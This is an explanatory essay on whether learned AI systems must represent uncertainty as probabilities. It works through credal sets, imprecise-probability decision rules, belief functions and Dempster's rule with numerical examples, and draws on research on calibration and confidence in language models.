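# Must a learned AI system represent uncertainty with probabilities?

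## What would it mean for an AI system's uncertainty not to be a probability?

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, weather models and large language models (which generate text by predicting it piece by piece) are all learned systems, and they have to give answers based on incomplete information. People usually express the remaining uncertainty as probabilities, with a number from 0 to 1 for each possible answer. They often let software act on these numbers. For example, a hospital's software might send a scan to a second doctor whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds 0.05.

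Probability is the standard way to represent uncertainty, but there are alternatives. A forecaster could give a range, such as 0.2 to 0.6, or decline to say which of two events is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a climate example to show why someone might want an alternative. If 0.75 seems a reasonable degree of belief that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, why not 0.7497 or 0.75001? Probability theory requires an exact number in every such case, whether or not the evidence supports one.

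### What the axioms require

Write Ω for the set of all the ways the world could be. A proposition corresponds to the part of Ω in which it is true, and a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number. Credences form a probability function p if they satisfy two conditions:

- p(X) lies between 0 and 1 for every proposition X, with 0 for the impossible proposition and 1 for the certain one;
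- if X and Y cannot both be true, then p(X or Y) = p(X) + p(Y).

The alternatives to probability drop the second condition, additivity. Additivity requires, among other things, that the values assigned to a proposition and its negation sum to 1.

A theory of belief also needs a rule for learning. In the Bayesian theory, the standard account of rational credence, an agent that learns E and nothing else conditions on E, which means it replaces p(X) with p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E).

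Suppose a diagnostic system assigns credence 0.5 to disease A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C, and treats it as certain that the patient has exactly one of them. By additivity, its credence in "B or C" must be 0.5. If a blood test then rules out A, conditioning raises B to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and C to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The ratio of B to C stays at 3 to 2, and the total is again 1.

Now suppose the system had given 0.5 to A and only 0.3 to "not A". These numbers break the probability axioms. If its designers meant them as probabilities, at least one is wrong. But they may have meant 0.5 as the share of the evidence that supports A and 0.3 as the share that tells against it. The missing 0.2 then measures the evidence that doesn't settle the matter, and the numbers contain no error. Uncertainty can therefore fail to be a probability through error or by design, and an argument against the erroneous numbers may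 not apply to the deliberate ones.

### Coherence and calibration

Credences are coherent if they agree with at least one probability distribution. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), a study of software that answers fixed questions with probabilities, gives a simple example of incoherence, in which the same case gets 0.7 for "the claim is supported" and 0.6 for "the claim is not supported". Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 0.7 happen about 70% of the time.

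A forecaster's probabilities can be coherent, meaning that they satisfy the probability axioms, and still be badly wrong. If a forecaster announces a 0.9 chance of rain and a 0.1 chance of no rain every morning in a city where it rains on one day in five, the forecasts are coherent but far too high for rain. The forecaster would not expect this error, because coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated. Anyone with a credence of 0.9 in rain each day expects rain on about nine days in ten.

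The opposite failure, good calibration without coherence, is less familiar. Suppose half the claims in a set are true. Asked "is it true?", a system gives 0.5 to every claim. Asked "is it false?", it gives 1 to each false claim and 0 to each true one. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the two numbers sum to 1.5 for every false claim and 0.5 for every true one. This is possible because calibration is averaged over many cases. Li and colleagues test coherence separately because good calibration on one form of question does not establish that the answers to different forms agree.

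### Chance and ignorance

Two people can both give heads a probability of 1/2 for different reasons. One knows that her coin is fair. The other knows that his coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four, but has no idea which. Researchers call uncertainty from chance in the process itself aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge about the process epistemic. The first person faces only aleatoric uncertainty, which practice tosses can't reduce. The second faces both kinds, and practice tosses will reduce the epistemic part. For learned systems, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) traces epistemic uncertainty to limited, biased or incomplete training data.

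Both coins have probability 1/2 of landing heads on a single toss, but they differ in the probabilities of longer sequences. With the fair coin, two heads in a row have probability 1/4, so after a first head the probability of a second is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, the same as before. With the odd coin, and a credence of 1/2 in each bias, two heads have probability ½ × 9/16 + ½ × 1/16 = 5/16. A first head therefore raises the probability of a second to (5/16)/(1/2) = 5/8. The ignorance appears in how much the forecast changes with new evidence. *It's all in your head* (2026) uses a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to defend the view that credences can describe chance as well as ignorance. If that is right, epistemic uncertainty is not by itself a reason to give up probability.

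The credence of 1/2 in each bias is hard to justify. A forecaster who knew nothing about the coin might instead spread belief evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1, and would then assign a probability of 1/3 to two heads and 2/3 to a second head after a first. Being handed the coin by a stranger gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either starting distribution. Those who think no single starting distribution is justified here want a richer representation, most often a credal set, which contains many distributions.

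The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is also less clear than the coins suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict it better than chance, so the distinction is clear only relative to a chosen model of the process. Measures of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and a forecaster has a credence of 1/2 in each. One measure is how much learning the coin's bias would reveal about the next toss. It has the largest value possible for a coin, because knowing the bias would settle the toss. Another measure falls as the set of possible models shrinks, and it is close to zero because only two models remain. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, uses a split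 belief like this to argue that researchers have no agreed concept of epistemic uncertainty.

### Where a learned system's uncertainty can be found

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a belief from the methods that elicit it and from the believer's own access to it. A similar distinction applies to learned systems. We can look for their uncertainty in at least four places, and different rules govern each.

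The most accessible is the output distribution. A classifier or language model computes a score f_i for each candidate answer, and a last step, the softmax, converts the scores into

q_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Whatever the scores, the results are positive and sum to 1, and the probability of a group of answers is the sum over its members. This is also true of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so additivity here is no evidence about what training produced. The guarantee also applies only within a single query. Three yes/no questions, one for each disease in the example above, involve three separate softmax steps, so the three "yes" values need not sum to 1, and in the systems that Li and colleagues tested, they usually did not.

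A network's internal state consists of activations, the thousands of numbers that pass from layer to layer. These numbers need not add up to any particular total. To read uncertainty from them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts, for instance, whether the answer is correct. The probe outputs a probability because the researchers designed it to. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about uncertainty, but not that they represent it as a probability.

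Disagreement among models can also measure uncertainty without being a probability. Developers can train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. Five models that give probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have the same average as five that all give 0.5. The spread of the predictions distinguishes the two cases, but it is not the probability of anything. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes one way to use such a spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

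Finally, a system can state probabilities in words or reveal them by its choices. When a language model writes "70%", the softmax determines the chance that it writes "70" rather than "60", but does not make that figure consistent with the next one it states. For choices, consider a bet that gains r points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise. If the system gives the event probability p, the bet's expected value is pr − (1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds 1/(r + 1). A system that maximises expected points and accepts the bet at r = 2 therefore reveals a probability above 1/3.

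A system's output probabilities, stated confidence and internal state can differ. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four language models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability of the chosen answer in the output distribution, asked each model in a separate step to rate its confidence, and later repeated the questions with the option to abstain. The two measures of confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped to predict abstention after allowing for the other. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted both measures, and neither measure added much to the information in the activations. Adding a "high confidence" or a "low confidence" pattern to the activations moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%, so the internal state influences whether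 the model abstains. Although the activations held more information about confidence than either measure, they separated right answers from wrong ones about as weakly as the output distribution did.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a gap between the internal state and the stated probabilities of a language model trained to forecast news events. Forecasts that the model gave a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time. A probe of the internal state had an average calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. This supports a little less than the title suggests, because the probe and the stated probabilities were equally good at separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones. They differed in scale, and the researchers had trained the probe on records of which forecasts turned out right. Another result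 is harder to dismiss. As the researchers raised the randomness of the model's text generation, the share of repeated runs on the same question that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while stated confidence stayed near 50%. Repeated runs of one model are not an ensemble, but the result shows that disagreement between runs can double while stated confidence barely changes.

Stronger systems seem to choose more consistently with the probabilities they state. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three settings, including screening for kidney disease, and asked sixteen questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability, while others posed the same decision as a probability threshold, a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error, or a bet. Weaker models often required a higher probability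 to act when the decision was posed as a bet, which might reflect caution about risk or inconsistency. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief which are "not necessarily held directly in terms of probabilities". In the strongest models, the effect of wording largely vanished, and a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. This is good evidence for one stable number behind many decisions, but not for additivity, because every question about a case concerned the same yes-or-no event.

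### Four senses of "forced"

The claim that a learned system must represent uncertainty with probabilities is ambiguous, because four different things could make this necessary, and each needs its own test.

Axioms about belief might show that an AI system's uncertainty must be a probability. The physicist Richard Cox proved, roughly, that if degrees of belief are real numbers that combine in certain reasonable ways, then they are probabilities up to a change of scale. This argument applies to learned systems only if they satisfy its premises. Advocates of ranges and sets reject the premise that a single number measures each belief.

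A second candidate is exploitability. If the system in Li and colleagues' example treats its credences of 0.7 and 0.6 as prices, it pays 0.70 for a ticket that returns 1 if the claim is supported, and 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the system spends 1.30 to receive 1 and loses 0.30 whether or not the claim is supported. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The test is whether only probabilities protect against such losses, or whether a system could also avoid them by declining some of the bets. It also matters whether anyone the system deals with could offer it these bets.

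Whether training pushes a system towards representing probabilities is a causal question, which arguments about ideal reasoners cannot settle. Developers commonly penalise a model's predictions so that the true probabilities would earn the lowest expected penalty. How much this shapes the model's output distribution, its internal state or its answers to separate questions depends on what the penalty applies to. Researchers can test this by working that out and then measuring trained models.

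In the remaining sense, whether a system's uncertainty is a probability is the designer's choice. A classifier with a softmax gives additive outputs because an engineer chose the softmax, and an engineer could replace it. Manchingal built image classifiers that output belief functions, which can assign support to "cat or dog" without dividing it between cat and dog. Engineers can test such an alternative by building it and measuring how well it works and what resources it needs. Even ten classes have 1,023 non-empty combinations, and Manchingal had to restrict the network to a small selection of them.

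## How do sets of probabilities represent uncertainty?

When no single starting distribution is justified, as with the stranger's coin, a forecaster can keep every distribution the evidence permits. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Convex means the set contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means it includes its boundary.

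Suppose three doctors examine the patient from the earlier example, who has exactly one of the diseases A, B and C. The doctors give different probabilities, and the hospital has no reason to prefer one doctor to another.

| | A | B | C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Doctor 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lower probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
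| Upper probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The credal set contains these three distributions and all their weighted averages. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* that checking the three original distributions is enough to find both, because an average never falls outside the range of the numbers averaged.

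Each doctor's probabilities are additive, but the lower probabilities are not. Those of A, B and C sum to only 0.6, and "B or C" has a lower probability of 0.5 although B and C have 0.2 each. This happens because doctor 3 gives B its lowest value and doctor 1 gives C its lowest, but no doctor gives both. The upper probabilities are not additive either, and those of A, B and C sum to 1.4. Either row determines the other, since the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation.

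The bounds leave out some of the information in the set. The distribution (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) satisfies every bound in the table, but it is not an average of the doctors' distributions, because only doctor 1 gives A as much as 0.5. Adding every distribution that satisfies the bounds would produce a larger credal set with the same lower and upper probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the set, rather than the interval for each proposition, as the representation of belief.

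Credal sets extend probability more than they reject it. Every member of a credal set obeys the probability axioms, and a set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution. The only thing dropped is the requirement to use a single distribution.

Using sets of probabilities does not justify every incoherent combination of answers. The 0.7 that the system gave to "the claim is supported" and the 0.6 it gave to "the claim is not supported" cannot both be lower probabilities, because no distribution gives both propositions at least those values. They could be upper probabilities for a set in which the probability of support runs from 0.4 to 0.7, but we would need independent reason to think the system was reporting upper bounds.

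### Buying prices and states of belief

The statistician Peter Walley gave the theory its standard form in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), and he started from bets. A gamble is a payoff that depends on an uncertain outcome. Its lower prevision is the agent's highest acceptable buying price, and its upper prevision is the agent's lowest acceptable selling price, in the terms of *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009). (Strictly, these are limits: the agent buys at any price below the first and sells at any price above the second.)

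*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. If a ticket pays 1 on heads, an agent with this credal set will buy it for less than 0.28 and sell it for more than 0.70. At prices in between, it will do neither. An agent with a single credence of 0.49 will buy the ticket for less than 0.49 and sell it for more.

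The gap also protects the first agent from a Dutch book. Its buying prices are 0.28 for a ticket on heads and 0.30 for a ticket on tails, so both together cost 0.58 and return 1. Prices that sum to less than 1 do not produce a Dutch book when the agent only has to buy at them. Walley does require that no collection of gambles cost more than it could ever return. He also requires each price to be consistent with what the other prices imply. He calls this coherence too, although it is a condition on prices and not on credences. For example, a gamble that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails is worth 2 for certain plus one ticket on heads, so an agent that will pay up to 0.28 for the ticket should pay up to 2.28 for the gamble. If it will pay only up to 2.10, nobody can exploit it, but its price for the gamble is lower than its price for the ticket implies.

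Prices and credal sets are two ways to describe the same uncertainty. Given buying prices for some gambles, Troffaes forms the credal set of all distributions under which each gamble's expected value is at least its price. The smallest expected value of a new gamble over this set is the highest buying price that the original prices imply for it. If the original prices guarantee a loss, the set is empty.

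The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that one-sided prices are poor evidence of belief, because someone might refuse every bet except at very favourable odds, whatever they think about the event. We could learn something about their belief from a single price for both buying and selling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets against this Mark Kaplan's answer that having to name some number does not give a person a reason to name 0.8. Both points seem right. A gap between buying and selling prices might come from caution, but making someone give a single price does not show that they had a single probability in mind.

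The philosopher Isaac Levi treats the set as the agent's state of belief, and the distributions in it as the ones the agent may use to evaluate its options. He contrasts this with a "black box" view, on which the agent has one exact probability function but we don't know which. He says an agent may refuse to name a number because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence warrants no exact number, rather than because of confusion about its own mind (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). A better probe would shrink a learned system's range if the range reflected only the probe's errors, but a range that reflected several diagnoses the training data cannot separate would remain even if engineers could read the network perfectly.

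### Updating every member

The standard rule for learning is to condition every member of the set on the evidence, leaving out any member that gave the evidence probability zero. Consider again the coin that lands heads either three times in four or one time in four, and suppose that credence in the heads-heavy bias runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Heads is three times as probable under that bias, so each head multiplies the odds in its favour by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. One head moves the interval to between 0.43 and 0.92. Once there have been four more heads than tails, the odds have grown by a factor of 81 and the interval runs from 0.953 to 0.997. The data have swamped the differences between the members. (Some evidence widens an interval instead, an effect called dilation.)

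Now suppose the initial credences run all the way from 0 to 1. The same 81-fold change in the odds moves the member that started at 1/82 to 1/2, and for any other value between 0 and 1, some member moves there. The interval is still 0 to 1, and it would be after a thousand more heads. Removing the members at exactly 0 and 1, which never change, does not help, because others start as close to 0 or 1 as we like. The tosses have changed every credence strictly between 0 and 1 without changing the range of the set, which philosophers call belief inertia.

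Walley accepted this result. He argued that complete ignorance is a trivial state that we should not expect to be useful in practice, but that learning is possible from a set that falls slightly short of it. If the credence starts between 0.01 and 0.99, seeing four more heads than tails gives an interval from 0.45 to 0.9999, and seeing eight more heads than tails raises the lower end to 0.985. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022) likewise treats total ignorance as a limiting case that an investigator will rarely be in. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

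However, *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) adopts Walley's argument that ignorance requires the full interval from 0 to 1. An ignorant agent should treat the possible outcomes alike, and should give an event the same probability however we divide up the alternatives. A uniform distribution fails the second condition, because it gives "the next marble is red" 1/2 when the alternatives are red and not red, and 1/3 when they are red, blue and yellow. Walley proved that an agent can satisfy both conditions only by assigning the full interval to every event that is neither certain nor impossible.

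He also proposed a model that seems to meet both conditions and still learn, the imprecise Dirichlet model. Suppose we draw marbles from a bag, putting each one back, and n of the first N are red. Each member of the set predicts as if there had been s extra draws at the start, a fraction t of them red, so its probability that the next marble is red is

(n + st) / (N + s).

The members share the same s, and t takes every value between 0 and 1. With s = 2, the interval before any draws is 0 to 1. After 7 red marbles in 10 draws, it runs from 7/12 to 9/12 (0.58 to 0.75), and after 70 in 100, it runs from 0.69 to 0.71. Before any draws, the set represents complete ignorance about the next marble, but the model can still learn because its members agree on s.

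Piatti and colleagues showed that this success depends on perfect observation. A red marble proves that the bag contains some red. But if the observer mistakes black for red even rarely, the bag may still contain no red, and members of the set that were nearly certain of this keep the lower probability at 0. In one of their examples, a medical test gives some false positives and some false negatives. However many people take the test, the bounds on the probability that the next person is ill stay at 0 and 1. With a single prior distribution, a very small error rate would hardly change the conclusion. Real measurements nearly always contain errors, so a learned system with a credal set has to begin with substantive assumptions, although these can be weaker than those of a system with a single distribution.

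Another way to avoid inertia is to drop members of the set that predicted the evidence badly. In the coin example, we start with every credence between 0 and 1 and observe four heads in a row. If we keep only the members that gave this run at least a tenth of the probability that the best member gave it, and then condition, the interval becomes 0.89 to 1. This method requires a threshold, which conditioning alone does not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the idea needs more work.

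### Three rules for making choices

A credal set gives each option a range of expected values, and these ranges often overlap, so the agent can't always choose the option with the highest expected value as it could with a single distribution. Troffaes compares several rules on a choice among six options, using the coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. An option's expected value is linear in that probability, so its lowest value is always at one end of the interval.

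| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Expected value at 0.28 | Expected value at 0.70 | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximin, maximality |
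| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | none |

Maximin expected value chooses the option whose worst expected value is highest. Here that is option 5, which yields 2.35 however the coin lands. Option 3 is second, with a worst expected value of 2.28.

Maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. It rejects option 4, which option 5 beats in this way, and option 6, which option 1 beats. That leaves four options. Option 5 is among them because every alternative's expected value falls below 2.35 somewhere in the interval.

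E-admissibility keeps an option if it is best under at least one member of the set. Option 2 is best when the probability of heads is below 0.4, option 3 between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 above 2/3. Option 5 is not best under any member, so E-admissibility excludes it, although maximin selects it.

Whether option 5 is worth considering depends on whether the agent can randomise. An agent that takes option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. This beats option 5 under every probability in the set, so an agent that can randomise has no use for option 5 under any of the three rules. If the agent must pick a single option, the case against option 5 is weaker. Its guaranteed payoff of 2.35 is then the highest available, and an agent that cares most about bad cases could reasonably take it.

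Which options are E-admissible also depends on whether the set is convex. If the set held only the two distributions at 0.28 and 0.70, option 2 would be best under the first and option 1 under the second, so the rule would reject option 3. But a convex set includes averages of its members, and two events can be independent under each member without being independent under the average. Suppose one expert gives each of two events probability 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the events as independent. The equal average gives each event probability 1/2 but gives both together 5/18, instead of the 1/4 that independence requires.

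More evidence can settle the disagreement between the rules. If the interval narrowed to between 0.45 and 0.60, all three would choose option 3 alone. Until then, maximality and E-admissibility permit several options, and Williamson objects that the agent then cannot decide. Defenders reply that a credal set is meant to show when the evidence does not rank the options. That is a fair reply about belief, but a deployed system still has to act, so its designers must add a way to choose among the remaining options or to refer the decision to a person. A series of choices raises a further difficulty, which the philosopher Adam Elga used to argue that credences should be sharp.

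### Where the boundary comes from

A credal set replaces one suspiciously exact number with two. If 0.49 was arbitrary, why aren't 0.28 and 0.70?

Sometimes the evidence determines the bounds of the set. Suppose records show that one component of a machine survives the year with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, but not whether the two tend to fail together. The probability that both survive is then at least 0.3 and at most 0.6. Choosing a single value requires an assumption that goes beyond the records, such as independence, which would give 0.42.

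More often, someone has to choose a cut-off. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, keep every model that gives the training data at least a fraction α of the probability that the best model gives them. For a coin that has landed heads 7 times in 10, the best model puts the probability of heads at 0.7. With α = 0.5 the plausible values run from 0.52 to 0.85, and with α = 0.1 from 0.37 to 0.93. The fraction has a clear meaning, and a higher α always gives a set inside the one from a lower α, but the data do not determine which α to use. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not agree on how to construct credal sets.

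In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the arbitrary choice is s, which controls how fast the interval narrows. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) reports that the usual value of 2 is controversial, and finds that it pulls estimates too quickly towards zero for kinds of failure not yet observed. A credal set can also be overconfident, as an example from *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) shows. A bag holds nine red marbles and one black, and the first draw is black. With s = 2, the interval for red on the next draw is 0 to 0.67, which excludes the true value of 0.9.

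How much the exact boundary matters depends on the decision rule. If we moved the lower bound in the table from 0.28 to 0.25, option 4 would be worth 2.375 at that bound, more than option 5, so maximality would no longer reject option 4. The other two rules would give the same answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the exact boundary of a credal set on practical grounds. It argues that a model of belief needs only as much detail as its use requires, just as someone computing a cannonball's path can ignore the moon. This works well for an engineer choosing a representation. It is less convincing if a credal set is meant to capture what an agent really believes, because an exact boundary then seems to misdescribe a vague state, and we seem to need sets of sets.

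### A distribution over distributions

Second-order distributions, which keep the many distributions but give each one a weight, are the main alternative to credal sets in machine learning. They still describe ignorance about the coin's bias, and updating them avoids inertia as long as the initial weights do not rule out the truth.

But the weights make it possible to average. If an agent gives weight μ(p) to each distribution p, it can compute

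p*(X) = Σ μ(p) p(X),

which is an ordinary probability. With the weight spread evenly over the interval from 0.28 to 0.70 (where an integral replaces the sum), the probability of heads is 0.49. Option 3 then has the highest expected value, 2.49, and the agent has no reason to hesitate between it and options 1 and 2. Nor can it decline to trade a ticket on heads over a wide range of prices. So if p* governs the agent's choices, the second-order distribution affects how the agent learns, but at any given moment the agent chooses exactly as if it had one distribution. It cannot reproduce the preference for known odds that Daniel Ellsberg described, which is one of the main motives for credal sets.

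Williamson takes this as a reason to stop at a single distribution, since otherwise the levels of uncertainty would continue without end. His opponents answer that the weights require even more unjustified precision than the original probability, because the agent now needs an exact weight for every distribution. But a credal set without weights treats a barely credible distribution the same as a well-supported one, which wastes information when the agent has grounds to distinguish them. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a compromise that adds a measure of reliability to the members of the set.

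An agent that assigns weights to probability distributions doesn't have to average them. It could instead ignore the distributions whose weight falls below some threshold and choose the option with the highest worst-case expected utility across the remaining distributions. It would then behave like an agent that has a credal set and follows the maximin rule. Whether a second-order distribution leads to the same choices as a credal set therefore depends on the decision rule used with it.

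## How do belief functions and possibility measures differ from probability?

A credal set represents ignorance by including every distribution consistent with the evidence. A belief function records how much of the evidence supports each set of outcomes, without dividing that support among the members of the set. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics in the 1960s as a theory of upper and lower probabilities, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls that he found the rules of probability convincing for chances but not for degrees of belief. He thought people might give some of their belief to single hypotheses and the rest only to groups of hypotheses.

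### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a mass function m, which divides a total of 1 among the non-empty sets of outcomes. The mass m(B) is the share of the evidence that supports B as a whole but nothing more specific. Every event A then has two values:

- its belief, bel(A), is the sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A, which is the evidence that implies A;
- its plausibility, pl(A), is the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A, which is the evidence that does not rule A out.

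The plausibility of an event is always 1 minus the belief in its negation.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die as an example. We are about to roll it and have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Each unseen face either has a star or is blank. The face with the star gives "star" a mass of 1/6, the two blank faces give "blank" a mass of 2/6, and the unseen faces give the remaining 3/6 to the set "star or blank". Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, and its plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. For a blank, the values are 2/6 and 5/6. The two beliefs sum to only 1/2, because half of the mass supports neither outcome in particular. If we turned over the other three faces, all the mass would move to single outcomes, and belief and plausibility would become equal. An ordinary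 probability distribution is a belief function of this kind. (A method called evidential deep learning trains neural networks to output masses.)

Lohn suggests 1/3 as a reasonable probability of a star, since one of the three faces we have seen has a star. Dividing the uncommitted mass equally between star and blank would give 5/12 instead. The belief function doesn't require us to assume either that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones, which gives 1/3, or that stars and blanks are equally likely on the unseen faces, which gives 5/12.

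Lohn wants experts to report belief and plausibility when they discuss catastrophic risk from AI. In one study, a sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The sceptics would have a mass of 0.4995 against catastrophe and 0.5 uncommitted, while the concerned group would have 0.0015 against and 0.998 uncommitted. Dividing the mass in favour by the total committed mass then gives 0.001 and 0.25. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked these experts for masses. The result also depends heavily on how masses are converted to probabilities. If each group had split its uncommitted mass equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same masses would have given probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.5.

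### Combining independent evidence

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions. We multiply the mass of each set B in one by the mass of each set C in the other, and give the product to the outcomes that B and C share. If they share none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the total conflict K and rescales what remains:

m₁₂(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) / (1 − K), summing over all pairs whose overlap is exactly A.

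Lohn illustrates the problem with two witnesses to a murder that had one culprit. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Her accusation assigns a mass of 0.8 to Mustard and 0.2 to the set of all suspects, because an unreliable witness's accusation is not evidence that Mustard is innocent. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum.

| Who is reliable | Product | Supports | After rescaling |
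|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | nobody (conflict) | 0 |
| Only Peacock | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard | 0.5 |
| Only Scarlett | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum | 0.375 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | no one in particular | 0.125 |

Belief in Mustard's guilt is 0.5 and its plausibility is 0.625. Lohn warns that we cannot always treat belief and plausibility as bounds on a probability, and this example shows why. If we treated them as bounds, Peacock's testimony would require the probability of Mustard's guilt to be at least 0.8, and Scarlett's would require the probability of Plum's to be at least 0.75. No distribution satisfies both. Dempster's rule still produces an answer because it treats the contradiction as evidence about which witness is reliable.

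If both witnesses had accused Mustard, only 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 would remain uncommitted, and belief in his guilt would be 0.95. Shafer traces this calculation to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop. The calculation requires the two bodies of evidence to be independent. If Scarlett is only repeating what Peacock told her, belief should stay at 0.8. When sources are independent, we can combine them in any order, which *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes as the rule's main attraction.

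The combined belief also depends on whether the mass that a source does not assign to a hypothesis is uncommitted or counts against it. Suppose two independent experts give 0.15 and 0.20 to a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's mass is uncommitted, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, higher than either expert's. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the conflict is 0.29 and the combined belief is 0.03/0.71 = 0.042, lower than either expert's. Bayes' theorem also gives 0.042, starting from even odds. A single number from each expert is not enough to determine which calculation to use.

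### Zadeh's counterexample

In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of meningitis, concussion and a brain tumour. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and colleagues, 2025) shows the calculation. The doctors' masses overlap only on the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 is conflict. The rule then divides the product by 1 − 0.9999, which gives the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million.

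But Bayes' theorem also makes the tumour certain if we start from equal credences and treat the doctors' numbers as independent evidence. This happens because the doctor who favours meningitis gives concussion no chance, and the doctor who favours concussion gives meningitis no chance. If neither has made a mistake, only the tumour is left. So the example shows that we should be careful about assigning zeros, but it is a poor reason to prefer probabilities to belief functions.

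One defence of Dempster's rule is to discount each doctor's masses for possible error before combining them. If we treat each doctor as 99% reliable, we multiply their masses by 0.99 and leave 0.01 uncommitted. The rule then gives about 0.49 each to meningitis and concussion, and 0.015 to the tumour. With 90% reliability, the tumour gets 0.01. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that both doctors may be equally reliable and that no theory determines in advance when to trust the rule's result. The discount does have to come from outside the theory, but its exact size hardly matters in this case.

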